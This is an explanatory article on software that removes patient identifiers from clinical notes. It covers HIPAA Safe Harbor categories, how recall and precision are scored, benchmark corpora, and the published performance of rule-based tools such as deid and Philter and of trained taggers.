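# Language models for removing patient identifiers from medical records

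## What has to be removed and how misses are counted

De-identification of medical records means removing or replacing the details that tie a record to a person, so that people outside the clinic can use the rest for research. Much of the information in these records is free text, such as discharge summaries, nursing notes and referral letters, where a name or a date can appear anywhere. People who remove these details by hand work slowly and miss some of them. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (Heider and Meystre, 2024) dates the first published system for doing this by computer to 1996. Early programs matched words against lists and patterns. Later ones learned from notes that people had marked up, and since 2023 researchers have also tried large language models, the general text-generating systems behind chatbots. Any of these programs can leave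 an identifier in the text or delete a word that identified nobody. The first error may expose a patient, while the second usually loses the reader one word.

In the invented note below, bold type marks what a US hospital would have to remove if it followed the checklist in federal privacy law.

> **Ruth Huntington**, aged **93**, came in from **Larkfield** on **14 March** 2024 after a fall. Record number **4471902**. Family history of Huntington disease. Dr. Osei examined her. Her daughter **Joan Pell** will collect her; phone **617-555-0148**.

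Seven continuous stretches of text, which researchers call spans, have to be removed. The year stays, and so does the second "Huntington", which names a disease. Words that can be either a person's name or a disease are a standard difficulty, and *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) uses the same word as an example. A program can replace each span with a blank or a surrogate, a realistic fake value. Surrogates keep the note readable, and if the program misses a real name, the reader cannot tell it from the invented ones (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*).

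### Identifiers under US law

The checklist comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines protected health information (PHI) as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably do so. A telephone number in a public directory is not PHI unless it is linked to such information, for example by appearing beside a diagnosis. Developers of de-identification tools use the term more narrowly, to mean the identifying items in a note.

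HIPAA gives a hospital two ways to de-identify its data. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know of any way the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small. In either case, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what the hospital does with the data, although HHS concedes that some risk remains.

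The Safe Harbor list has 18 categories, starting with names, which Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, read as covering full and partial names but not initials. Places smaller than a state must be removed, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share them. Any age over 89 must also be removed, along with every part of a date except the year if the date relates directly to the patient. The list also covers telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, and Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and licence or certificate numbers. It includes vehicle and device serial numbers, web and IP addresses, biometric data such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs. The last category is any other unique number, characteristic or code. Few of these occur in an ordinary note. In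 889 discharge summaries, Uzuner and colleagues found only six of the 17 categories that can appear as text.

The Safe Harbor list applies to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so Joan Pell's name must be removed but Dr. Osei's may stay. Many institutions also remove the names of clinicians and hospitals, under the list's catch-all category. Most quasi-identifiers may stay too. These are details that identify a person only in combination, such as an age of 52, a district and a rare diagnosis. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. A tool could leave that description in and still score perfectly against the list.

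### One output, six scores

To score a tool, people mark every identifier in a set of notes by hand, and these marks serve as the gold standard. Recall is the share of those identifiers that the tool removes, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the tool's removals that were identifiers, so it falls when the tool removes harmless text, which is called over-redaction.

Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The general form is Fβ = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), where a β above 1 favours recall. If a tool finds TP identifiers, misses FN and makes FP needless removals, then F2 = 5PR/(4P + R) = 5TP/(5TP + 4FN + FP), so one miss counts as much as four needless removals. In general, one miss counts as much as β² needless removals, so F1 weights both errors equally. Uzuner and colleagues, who ran the first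 shared test of de-identification systems, acknowledged that recall generally matters more than precision, but they used F1 because nobody had established by how much.

Now suppose that a tool returns the invented note in this state:

> XXX Huntington, aged XXX, came in from Larkfield on XXX after a XXX. Record number XXX. Family history of Huntington disease. Dr. XXX examined her. Her daughter XXX will collect her; phone XXX.

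The tool removed "Ruth" but left the surname, perhaps because it matched the disease. It missed the town, removed the year along with the day and month, mistook "fall" for a season, and deleted the doctor's name, which Safe Harbor does not require. How well the tool did depends on the unit of counting and on what qualifies as a match. Heider and Meystre distinguish three rules for matching spans. Partial matching accepts any overlap between the removal and the identifier. Full containment requires the removal to cover the whole identifier, though it may extend past the edges. Exact matching requires the same first and last character.

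| Unit of counting | Identifiers found | Correct removals | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span, partial match | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 86% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Span, fully contained | 5 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 71% | 63% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Span, exact match | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 57% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Word | 8 of 10 | 8 of 11 | 80% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Character (spaces left out) | 40 of 59 | 40 of 52 | 68% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
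| Whole document | 0 of 1 free of leaks | – | 0% | – | – | – |

Partial matching gives the tool credit for finding a patient's name even if the surname is still in the note. Exact matching can record a miss when nothing has leaked, as when a tool deletes all of "14 March 2024" but the labelled text starts or ends at a different point. For privacy, full containment is the most informative of the span rules. The document score is stricter, because one leftover identifier anywhere in the note brings it to zero.

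The two matching rules also give different results on real tools. Heider and Meystre found that deid, an older rule-based program, did passably on names under partial matching but worst of all the tools they compared when the whole name had to be removed. Similarly, Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, reports that on a set of discharge summaries another rule-based program, Philter, covered at least part of 99.4% of the identifier spans but only 83.3% of the identifying characters. Either figure alone is misleading about how well the program works.

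Scores also change with the list of identifiers. The rules for the widely used 2014 test collection are stricter than Safe Harbor, so its annotators marked doctors' names and all years. Marking the invented note by these rules raises exact-match recall from four of seven (57%) to six of eight (75%), although the tool's output is the same.

A pooled score can hide the worst failures. In the test set that Uzuner and colleagues prepared in 2006, patients' names made up 245 of 5,245 identifiers, while dates and ID numbers made up almost three fifths. A tool that missed every patient's name but caught everything else would have a recall of 95.3%, just above the 95% that Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer (2018) describe in *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* as the field's rule of thumb for acceptable accuracy. Recall by category is therefore more informative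 than any total, and recall on patients' names matters most.

### Putting a price on a miss

The F2 score counts one missed identifier as heavily as four needless removals. Hospitals usually give a miss much more weight than that, and a short calculation converts any chosen weight into a rule for the tool.

Suppose that a model puts the probability that a span is an identifier at p. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving a real identifier in the text, and C_extra the cost of deleting a harmless span. Leaving the span in place has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_extra. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

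p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_extra,

which rearranges to

p > C_extra / (C_miss + C_extra).

If a miss and a needless deletion are equally bad, a word should be deleted when its probability of being an identifier exceeds 0.5, the usual default for a model that chooses between two labels. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.09. At 100 times it is 1/101, or about 0.01. (An F-score with this last weighting would need β = 10.) Suppose a model gives "Larkfield" a probability of 0.04, because the town was not in its training data and the word could be a brand of hip implant, and gives "fall" 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the town's name in the record, while a threshold of 0.01 would remove both words, including "fall", the reason for the admission.

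The rule depends on p being accurate. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, about one in a hundred of the spans to which it gives 0.01 are identifiers. Checking this requires annotators to mark many hundreds of low-probability spans, which they have the least reason to examine. The weights the rule gives to misses and needless deletions are also rough. Heider and Meystre rank patients' names as more revealing than clinicians' names, and clinicians' names as more revealing than hospitals' names, which supports setting a separate threshold for each category. The harm from a deletion also varies, since losing "Osei" hardly affects a researcher but losing "fall" may make the note useless.

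A tool's operating point is the balance of recall and precision at which someone runs it. A tagger is a model trained on marked notes to label each word as an identifier or not, and users change its operating point by moving the threshold. A generative language model often has no such threshold. When asked to de-identify a note, it returns a list of the identifiers it found or a rewritten text. Some services also report the probability of each generated word, but these probabilities cover only the words in the answer. A name the model never listed has no probability, so lowering a threshold cannot recover it.

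Operators of such models therefore shift the balance in other ways. They can prompt the model to remove anything doubtful, or show it examples of text that should stay. They can also combine it with other detectors, as Burkin does by deleting every span that any detector reports. This raises recall but usually lowers precision. Either way, the operator has a few fixed settings instead of a continuous scale, and has to work out afterwards how many extra harmless deletions come with each additional identifier caught. If one setting catches one more identifier than another for every 30 additional harmless deletions, it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 30 such deletions.

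### The four standard corpora

People building de-identification tools need notes that still contain identifiers, but hospitals cannot release notes until someone has de-identified them. Uzuner and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem. They marked the real identifiers, replaced them with surrogates and released the result. Nearly all published scores for English are based on collections made this way.

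The oldest series comes from i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a research centre based at Partners HealthCare in Boston from 2004 to 2014, according to Harvard Medical School's *n2c2 nlp*. The i2b2 2006 corpus has 889 discharge summaries, 669 for training and 220 for testing. Three annotators checked the output of an automatic system in successive passes. The team then scrambled the digits of numbers and shuffled the syllables of old names to make new ones, such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital". To make the test hard, the team raised the share of patients' names with at least one word outside the dictionaries from 34% in the authentic notes to 80% in the released ones, and gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases or treatments. The best systems still scored an F1 above 98%.

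The i2b2 2014 corpus is larger than the 2006 one, and its rules are broader. *Data Sets*, the catalogue of i2b2's successor, n2c2, lists 1,304 records of 296 diabetic patients, again from Partners. Developers train on 790 of these records and test on 514, as in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*. Each patient has several records over time, which makes the collection more realistic. It would also make a real collection of this kind more dangerous, since details scattered across the records can together identify a patient. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* describes the guidelines as more risk-averse than those of 2006, with all years counted as identifiers.

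PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data, distributes 2,434 nursing notes on 163 intensive-care patients, with surrogate identifiers. Burkin, using the Safe Harbor list, counted 1,733 identifiers in them, fewer than one per note. The i2b2 2006 summaries have about 22 each, on a somewhat broader list. Precision figures from two corpora are comparable only if the density of identifiers is similar. For example, a tool that found every identifier but also deleted one harmless word per note would have a precision of about 96% on the summaries and 42% on the nursing notes.

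The nursing notes come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), by far the biggest of the four, with more than two million free-text notes according to *The 2nd Workshop on Clinical Natural Language Processing*. Its curators de-identified it before release, and the current version, MIMIC-IV-Note, has a row of underscores in place of each identifier. It has no gold standard. To test tools on it, Burkin filled the blanks in 1,000 discharge summaries with invented names, dates and places, and treated each one as an identifier to find. This gold standard includes only the identifiers that the earlier de-identification caught. A real identifier that it missed would count as ordinary text, and a tool that correctly removed it would lose precision.

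All four corpora come from Boston, including MIMIC, whose notes are from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They reflect American names, American formats for dates and telephone numbers, and the note-writing habits of two hospital systems. The two most used for scoring identifiers by hand are 12 and 20 years old. Systems can score much worse on unfamiliar notes. In 2016, organisers ran existing systems, without retraining, on 1,000 psychiatric notes. According to Yogarajan and colleagues, the best reached an F1 of 0.80, the fifth-best 0.53 and the seventh 0.19. With training on the new notes, the leading team reached 0.91. Nobody can repeat that test today because n2c2 does not release the psychiatric notes for outside research. The surrogates are a further weakness because they may be more regular than real names and numbers or, as in the 2006 corpus, much stranger.

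Access to the i2b2 collections has narrowed too. Burkin reported in November 2026 that they were not open to new registration. A month earlier, *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) still described the 2014 corpus as available from Harvard's data portal under a data use agreement. Both statements can be true if teams that registered earlier keep their copies. Without access, newcomers cannot check the scores in most of the older literature or test a new model on the same data.

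A language model may have seen the test data during training, a problem that older tools did not have. n2c2 forbids users to post its data on other websites, specifically including the code-sharing site GitHub, but copies appeared there and Harvard Medical School (2020) sent GitHub a takedown notice. Anyone can download the deid software package, which contains the identifiers in the nursing notes and a scrubbed version of every note. *A large language model for electronic health records* lists half a billion words of MIMIC notes among the training text of a clinical model built on data from the University of Florida's hospitals. A high score on these corpora is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on a sample of a hospital's own unpublished notes, although none of this proves that a particular model memorised a particular answer key. Burkin advises users to measure recall on such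 a sample before relying on any tool.

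## deid and Philter: rules and dictionaries

Researchers still compare newer tools with deid and Philter, two free programs that use hand-written patterns and word lists. deid, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2008, deletes only the words its rules mark as identifiers. Philter, which the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published in 2020, deletes every word except those its rules mark as safe. These opposite defaults account for much of the difference in their scores.

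### How the rules work

Identifiers with a regular shape are the easiest to find. A program can remove telephone numbers by searching for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. Clinical notes contain many other numbers, so such a pattern usually includes a condition on the neighbouring words. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, by Neamatullah and colleagues, describes deid, which exempts numbers that follow terms such as "Tidal Volume", a measure of breathing. To find ages over 89, deid looks for a number from 90 to 125 next to a phrase such as "years old". It shifts all the dates in a patient's notes by the same random number of days, so a researcher can still work out how long the patient was in hospital.

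Names have no regular shape, so deid compares each word with lists of names from the US Census. Many of those names are also ordinary words, so it treats a name as ambiguous if it also appears in a list of English words or in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. It deletes unambiguous names wherever they occur, but deletes an ambiguous name only if the context indicates a person, for example if the name follows "Mr.", "Dr." or "wife", or is next to another possible name.

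In the invented note about Ruth Huntington from the previous section, deid can remove "Osei" even if it is on no list, because "Dr." precedes it. It removes "Pell" because it deletes any word after a first name unless it is a common word or a medical term. "Huntington" is a medical term, but deid removes it because it stands next to "Ruth" and the program deletes two possible names in a row. The program then deletes every other occurrence of the names it has found, both in that note and in the patient's later notes. This catches a visitor whom the nurse calls "her son Tom" on Monday and just "Tom" on Thursday. It would also delete the "Huntington" in "Huntington disease", unless a list of diseases named after people protects it. The original list had only about 25 entries, according to Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues (2010), in *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records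 free-text data in Ontario, Canada*.

deid's rule about neighbouring names can also delete clinical findings. In nursing shorthand, "PERL, MAE" means that the patient's pupils are equal and react to light and that the patient moves all extremities. Both abbreviations could also be names, so deid deletes them when they appear together.

The names of towns and hospitals have fewer clues around them than people's names, because no title like "Dr." comes before them. A nurse may also shorten General Hospital to "GH". To find these names, deid depends heavily on a list of local places, and if "Larkfield" were not on it, the town's name would probably stay in the note.

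### The published figures for deid

In 2,434 nursing notes, deid missed 59 of 1,779 identifiers, a recall of 0.967, at a precision of 0.749. (The count includes years and clinicians' names, which are outside Safe Harbor.) Burkin ran the program again in 2026 and reproduced these figures exactly. They are a best case, because deid's developers had refined the rules on these same notes and had given the program lists of the surrogate names of the patients and clinicians, and of the towns and hospitals. Without those local lists, misses rose to 295 and recall fell to 0.834. Even then, deid missed only one of 54 patients' names and 24 of 593 clinicians' names. Places made up 231 of the 295 misses, and recall on them fell from 0.97 to 0.37.

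A separate test used 1,836 notes, totaling 296,400 words, that were not used in development. An early version of deid cleaned the notes, and 14 reviewers searched the output for anything it had missed, with a financial reward for whoever found the most. Nobody marked all the identifiers in the original notes. The paper's breakdown by type lists 78 misses, although its abstract gives 90. Of the 78, 49 were names, but none was a patient's full name or surname.

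Calculating recall also requires the total number of identifiers, which the team did not have. They assumed that the new notes had as many identifiers per 100,000 words as the first collection, about 474. The reviewers had found about 27 missed identifiers per 100,000 words, so estimated recall was 1 − 27/474, or 0.943. If the new notes had a fifth fewer identifiers than assumed, the same number of misses would give a recall of 0.93.

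The estimate also assumes that the reviewers found everything. Each reviewed about 130 notes, so each note had roughly one reviewer. When three clinicians independently marked the first collection, they found an average of 81% of the identifiers, and the weakest found 63%. If the reviewers found 81% of the identifiers that deid left behind, deid actually missed about 96 and its recall was again about 0.93. Neamatullah and colleagues concluded that deid did better than one person working alone but probably not well enough for public release of the notes.

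### Deleting whatever is not known to be safe

Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, argued that identifiers vary without limit from one hospital to another, while harmless words vary much less. They therefore put most of their effort into recognising the harmless words. Philter processes a note in this order:

1. It splits the text into words at spaces and symbols.
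2. It marks short phrases as safe if they match one of 133 patterns. A dose such as "50 mg" is safe.
3. It marks identifiers that match one of 171 other patterns, such as email addresses, telephone numbers and the words after a salutation.
4. A statistical program labels each word's part of speech, so that "White" is an adjective in "White fluid" and a proper noun in "John White".
5. It marks a word as an identifier if the word is a proper noun and also appears on a list of first names or surnames. Four further patterns catch names next to these.
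6. It compares the words that still have no mark with a list of about 195,000 medical and common English words, and marks the matches as safe.
7. It marks initials beside a name as identifiers, then replaces everything except the safe words with asterisks.

The last step, which determines what happens to unrecognized words, matters most. If a town, a foreign surname or a misspelled name appears on no list and nothing around it suggests an identifier, deid leaves it in the text and Philter deletes it. The same happens to an unlisted drug name, which deid correctly keeps and Philter removes unnecessarily. Incomplete lists therefore lower deid's recall and Philter's precision.

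| Program | Notes | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid | 2,434 nursing notes used in development | 96.7% | 74.9% | Neamatullah and colleagues |
| deid | 1,836 other nursing notes | 94% (estimated) | not measured | Neamatullah and colleagues |
| deid | 2,000 UCSF notes | 85.1% | 90.6% | Norgeot and colleagues |
| Philter | 2,000 UCSF notes | 99.5% | 78.3% | Norgeot and colleagues |
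| deid | i2b2 2014 test set | 69.8% | 89.5% | Norgeot and colleagues |
| Philter | i2b2 2014 test set | 99.9% | 78.6% | Norgeot and colleagues |

For every 1,000 identifying words in the UCSF notes, deid would miss about 149 and delete 88 harmless words, while Philter would miss about 5 and delete 276 harmless words. Philter would therefore delete about 1.3 extra harmless words for each additional identifying word it caught, a trade-off almost any hospital would accept.

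The comparison favours Philter in some ways. Its developers had built it using 2,500 other notes from the same hospital, whereas deid ran as downloaded, with place lists for a distant region. For the i2b2 test, Philter's developers also changed the answer key, relabelling years, seasons, weekdays, country names and ages under 90 as harmless and removing some unrealistically short patient numbers. The changes are defensible, since most of them bring the key closer to Safe Harbor, but they make the 99.9% hard to compare with other published scores on the same notes. Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse*, cite this preprocessing as an example of why results are hard to reproduce even on a standard benchmark.

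Independent tests confirm that Philter gives up precision for recall and that deid does the opposite, but they do not confirm how much each gives up. Across four collections, Heider and Meystre found that Philter's recall was on average 11.2 points higher than its precision, while deid's precision was 17.1 points higher than its recall. In their tests, deid's recall on names averaged only 48.8%. But when Burkin ran both programs and a language model on deid's own nursing notes, Philter had a precision of 6.7% and found fewer identifiers than deid did. Identifiers are rare in those notes, which lowers any program's precision, and much of the text is shorthand and readings that a list of standard vocabulary probably does not cover.

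### What a recall-weighted score rewards

Philter's developers ranked programs by recall first and F2 second. McMurry, Fitch and colleagues (2013), in *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling*, had already given recall much more weight, after their ethics board told them it was the most important measure for patient privacy. Like Philter, their program, Scrubber, starts from harmless words, but it learns to recognise them. The team trained a classifier on the differences between the words in clinical notes and those in 10,000 journal articles and ten medical vocabularies. They used journal articles because these do not name patients.

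On the 220 test summaries of the i2b2 2006 corpus, Scrubber had 98% recall and 62% precision, for an F1 of 76%. Against the seven teams in the original contest, it would have come first in recall and last in precision. Its F10, which counts one miss as heavily as 100 needless deletions, was 98%, the same as its recall, because precision hardly affects F10.

The effect is clearest in a check the team ran after replacing the corpus's odd surrogates with real hospital names and the names of US inventors. Between the basic and final versions of the classifier, precision rose from 50% to 61% and F1 from 67% to 75%, while F10 was 98% for both. For every 1,000 identifying words, the basic version deleted about 990 harmless words and the final version about 630.

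F10 can give a useless program a high score. The summaries averaged 520 words, of which 39 were identifying. A program that deleted every word would have 100% recall and 7.5% precision, so its F1 would be 0.14 but its F10 would be 0.89. A hospital that selects tools by F10 therefore also needs a minimum precision, or it will have no reason to prefer the more readable of two safe outputs.

Like any pooled score, F10 also weights all misses equally. More than half of the words Scrubber missed were "of" in the name of a hospital. In 12 of the 220 summaries, however, it removed only part of a name, for example the surname but not the first name.

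### Names, misspellings and local shorthand

Names that are also words are the hardest for any list to handle. Norgeot and colleagues counted 16,095 names that were also medical terms or common English words. Philter was deleting too much ordinary text because the part-of-speech program often mistook capitalised words for proper nouns, so they removed 855 words, such as "home" and "child", from the list of names. This let some patients' names through. Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues (2023) report in *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* that the names Long, Field and May could remain in cleaned notes at UCSF.

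They solved this by looking up each patient's own name in the hospital's database and deleting it wherever the word was a proper noun. deid's 2008 design included such a lookup. Philter's developers left it out in 2020 because the lists were messy, with drug names entered as patients' names, and covered only 80% of the names in the notes. The rest were mostly relatives' names and misspellings. An incomplete list still helps when added to the other rules.

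A misspelled name such as "Willaim" matches neither a list of names nor the patient's own record. The developers of deid tried adding a spell-checker, but it found few extra names and deleted much more ordinary text. They relied on context instead, so deid removes the name in "Mr. Willaim" but may miss it in "Willaim slept well". Typing errors can also join a name to a number, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to write a special rule for strings such as "1-1-1bill".

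Local abbreviations cause trouble in every language. *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling*, a 2025 Korean study, gives the example of "CMC", which can stand for Catholic Medical Center. In the same notes, "1.2–1.7" could be a range of dates or a medical value, and a pattern based on the digits alone cannot distinguish them.

### Keeping the lists up to date

Tu and colleagues adapted deid for family practices in Ontario. They turned off date removal because they needed the dates for research. With no other changes, the program had a recall of 83.4% on their notes. Adding Canadian lists of towns, businesses and clinics, and patterns for Canadian postcodes and health card numbers, raised recall to 91.5%. Adding a register of more than 700,000 surnames did not help, nor did adding another 600 diseases named after people. Some errors needed their own rules. The program mistook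 "fitness to drive" for a street address, and "G2P1A1", a summary of a woman's pregnancies, has the same format as a Canadian postcode.

By then recall was 92.6% and precision 72.7%. To keep more of the clinical text, the team added a "do not remove" list of drugs, body parts and common clinical phrases that overrode every other rule. Precision rose to 91.3% and recall fell to 88.3%. For every 1,000 identifiers, the program missed about 43 more and made about 260 fewer needless deletions, or about six fewer for each extra miss. These figures are rough because the sample grew from 750 notes to 1,000 between the two measurements. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad as a needless deletion would be better off without the list. On notes from other practices, recall fell to 86.7% in one sample and 80.2% in another.

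Newer programs make it easier to supply local lists. Sundrelingam, Parimoo and colleagues (2025) describe *pyDeid*, a rule-based tool that accepts a hospital's own names and patterns. According to documentation published by GEMINI, users can load the names without saving them to disk. Across pyDeid's configurations, the best recall was 0.950, the best precision 0.889 and the best F1 0.904, so no single configuration achieved both the best recall and the best precision on the same notes.

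UCSF had the resources for a much longer effort, which took three years, according to the University of California's *Philter automated clinical notes de-identification pipeline*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave an outside firm five successive samples of two million cleaned notes, and the firm searched each for more than 70 million known patient details. After each round they changed the rules. They added towns with fewer than 30,000 people, and a list of 43,000 gene symbols that Philter had been deleting as names. Norgeot and colleagues had described one remaining error, in which Philter removed only half of a patient's six-word name, as almost trivially easy to fix. Most such errors are easy to fix once found, but by then they were so rare that the firm had to search millions of notes to find them.

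## Trained taggers, from the i2b2 corpora to Stanford's SHIELD

UCSF improved Philter by searching for its mistakes and writing rules to fix them. A tagger instead learns from notes with the identifiers marked, so if the notes contain enough similar cases, nobody has to write a rule for surnames that follow "her daughter Joan".

### How a tagger learns

Developers first turn the marks into one label per word. They usually label the first word of an identifier B, any later word in it I, and every other word O. In the invented note about Ruth Huntington, "Ruth" gets B, the "Huntington" beside it gets I, and the "Huntington" in "Huntington disease" gets O. For each word, the model computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability as the error. If the model gives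 "Osei" a 0.2 chance of being a name, the error is 1.6, and at 0.9 it is 0.1. The program then makes many small changes to the model's weights to reduce the total error.

For years the standard method was the conditional random field (CRF). Developers wrote a list of features by hand, such as whether a word has a capital letter and which word comes before it, and training set a weight for each feature. A CRF also has a weight for each pair of neighbouring labels. It picks the sequence of labels with the highest total

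Σ [s(word, label) + a(previous label, label)],

where s is the score of a label for a word and a is the weight of the transition between two labels. Suppose that "Huntington" by itself scores one point higher as an ordinary word than as a name, because the disease is common in the notes. If moving from one name word to another is worth two points more than moving from a name to ordinary text, the model labels "Ruth Huntington" as a name. After "history of" there is no such bonus, so the disease stays in the note.

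Neural networks made the hand-written features unnecessary. The tagger in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, a 2020 study from Google Research, represents each word by 200 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. It adds 25 more for the spelling and a marker for capital letters, then reads the sentence in both directions. A CRF layer still chooses the final sequence of labels. BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ClinicalBERT, process all the words of a passage together. Developers first train them on large amounts of unmarked text, often by making them fill in hidden words, and then on marked notes.

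Because a tagger scores every word, its operator can move the threshold after training. The Google team did this by adjusting the score for "not an identifier" before the CRF layer. With only two labels, the effect is easy to calculate. If the identifier score exceeds the other score by d, the probability of an identifier is 1/(1 + e^−d), and the tagger removes the word when d is above zero. Lowering the "not an identifier" score by b makes it remove the word when d is above −b, which is the same as a probability above 1/(1 + e^b). This equals the cost-based threshold C_extra/(C_miss + C_extra) when

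b = ln(C_miss / C_extra).

A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a needless deletion would set b to about 4.6. The formula is only approximate with many labels and a CRF layer, and a badly calibrated model needs a different value.

### The two i2b2 contests

Both i2b2 corpora come from contests in which teams trained their systems on marked notes and then ran them on a separate test set. In 2006, seven teams submitted 16 sets of results. The systems found most of the invented names, even though no dictionary contained them. Uzuner and colleagues report that the systems had more trouble when the organisers had named patients or doctors after diseases or treatments. One team spent four hours adapting an existing program, Carafe, and reached an F1 of 0.966 on whole phrases, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *de identification challenge spurs automatic schemes*. Further tuning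 raised the score to 0.974. Uzuner told the magazine that whether 98% accuracy was good enough was a question for policymakers.

Ten teams took part in 2014, when the list of identifiers was longer. The best system had an F1 of 0.936 on the full list and 0.957 on the HIPAA categories alone, according to Yogarajan and colleagues. Most of the leading teams combined a CRF with hand-written rules, and several used only rules for telephone and record numbers. Of the five leading systems in the survey, the only one without rules scored lowest, at 0.755. Most systems handled dates and ages easily, but none scored above 0.69 on professions. About 70% of the winning system's 1,161 errors were identifiers it missed completely.

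By 2017, neural taggers had F1 scores of about 0.98 on the same corpus. Some of that gain may come from a different way of counting.

### The price of two more points of recall

The Google team trained a separate tagger on each of three corpora, then raised each tagger's recall as far as possible while keeping precision at 85% or more.

| Corpus | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014, before adjustment | 97.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
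| i2b2 2014 | 99.1% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| i2b2 2006 | 99.6% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| MIMIC discharge summaries | 97.1% | 96.3% | 96.7% |

The i2b2 2014 test notes contained 15,201 identifying items by the team's count. At a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 98.3%, a tagger would miss about 440 of them and delete about 255 harmless items. After adjustment it missed 116, which implies a recall of 99.2%, slightly above the published figure, and deleted about 2,500 harmless items. Each additional identifier caught came with about seven more needless deletions. The adjustment is worthwhile for a hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad as a needless deletion, but not for one that uses the F2 score, which weights a miss four times as heavily. F1 fell by six points, so a contest that used F1 would have ranked the original setting higher, despite its having almost four times as many misses.

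Only 14 of the 116 misses were names. Three were doctors' initials, one was the "I" after a patient's name, and one was a mistake in the answer key. The other nine were names that are also ordinary words, as in "saw Guy in PT" and "Strong to cover for". Philter also had trouble with such names. A tagger can use the surrounding words to recognise a name, but clipped notes like these contain few clues.

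The tagger needlessly deleted names that have become medical terms, such as the St. Jude heart valve, the Foley catheter and the Bruce Protocol, an exercise test. In "Ms Mitchel awoke feeling", it labeled "awoke" a surname because it was the second word after a title. It also deleted the misspelling "Interesetd". A list of medical terms would prevent some of these errors.

### The same taggers on unfamiliar notes

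All of these scores come from notes in the same collection the tagger was trained on. When the Google team ran the i2b2 2014 tagger unchanged on the PhysioNet nursing notes, recall was 76.6% and precision 60.5%. Of the 441 identifiers it missed, 272 were places, mostly abbreviations that do not occur in the i2b2 notes, such as "MICU" for an intensive care unit. The tagger did better on names, finding between 92.5% and 95.5% of them in the nursing notes and in three kinds of MIMIC notes.

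A single missed pattern can cause nearly all of a tagger's misses. A tagger trained on MIMIC discharge summaries found only 65.7% of the identifiers in MIMIC radiology reports, but 577 of its 597 misses were the seven-digit record number at the top of each report. Adding a simple rule for ID numbers raised recall to 99.4%. On MIMIC echocardiogram reports, the same tagger had a recall of 99.7% unchanged. The team couldn't tell from overall recall that the radiology problem was so easy to fix, and learned this only by reading the misses.

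A small amount of local marking also helps. The team trained the i2b2 2014 tagger further on marked names from the new collection. For radiology reports, which are much alike, about 20 names were enough to improve on the unchanged tagger. Discharge summaries needed about 80 and nursing notes about 100. With more than about 500 names from the discharge summaries, starting from the i2b2 tagger no longer helped, and about 1,000 gave the same recall as full local training.

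Hospitals can also improve a tagger with notes that nobody has marked for identifiers. When the team replaced its general-purpose word representations with ones derived from two million MIMIC notes, recall on the nursing notes rose from 76.2% to 81.8%. Representations from smaller sets of notes that were more similar to the test notes helped little or not at all because their vocabulary was too small.

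### A transformer that found 39% of the names

BERT-type models, also called transformers, can do much worse on unfamiliar notes than the Google tagger did. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, scored six programs with the same procedure. One of them, a RoBERTa model trained on the i2b2 2014 corpus, found 39% of the words in names in a test set of 502 PhysioNet nursing notes, while the dictionary programs deid and pyDeid each found 97%. The table gives recall on names for five of the collections.

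| Notes | RoBERTa | pyDeid | deid |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| PhysioNet nursing notes | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| Australian pathology reports | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Radiology reports, Toronto children's hospital | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| Radiology reports, Hamilton, Ontario | 63% | 93% | 68% |

The dictionary programs had an advantage on the nursing notes, because the developers of both programs had worked with notes from the same Boston hospital. The test was also small, with 228 name words, only about 20 of which belonged to patients. RoBERTa missed about 140 of the 228, and the dictionary programs missed about seven each.

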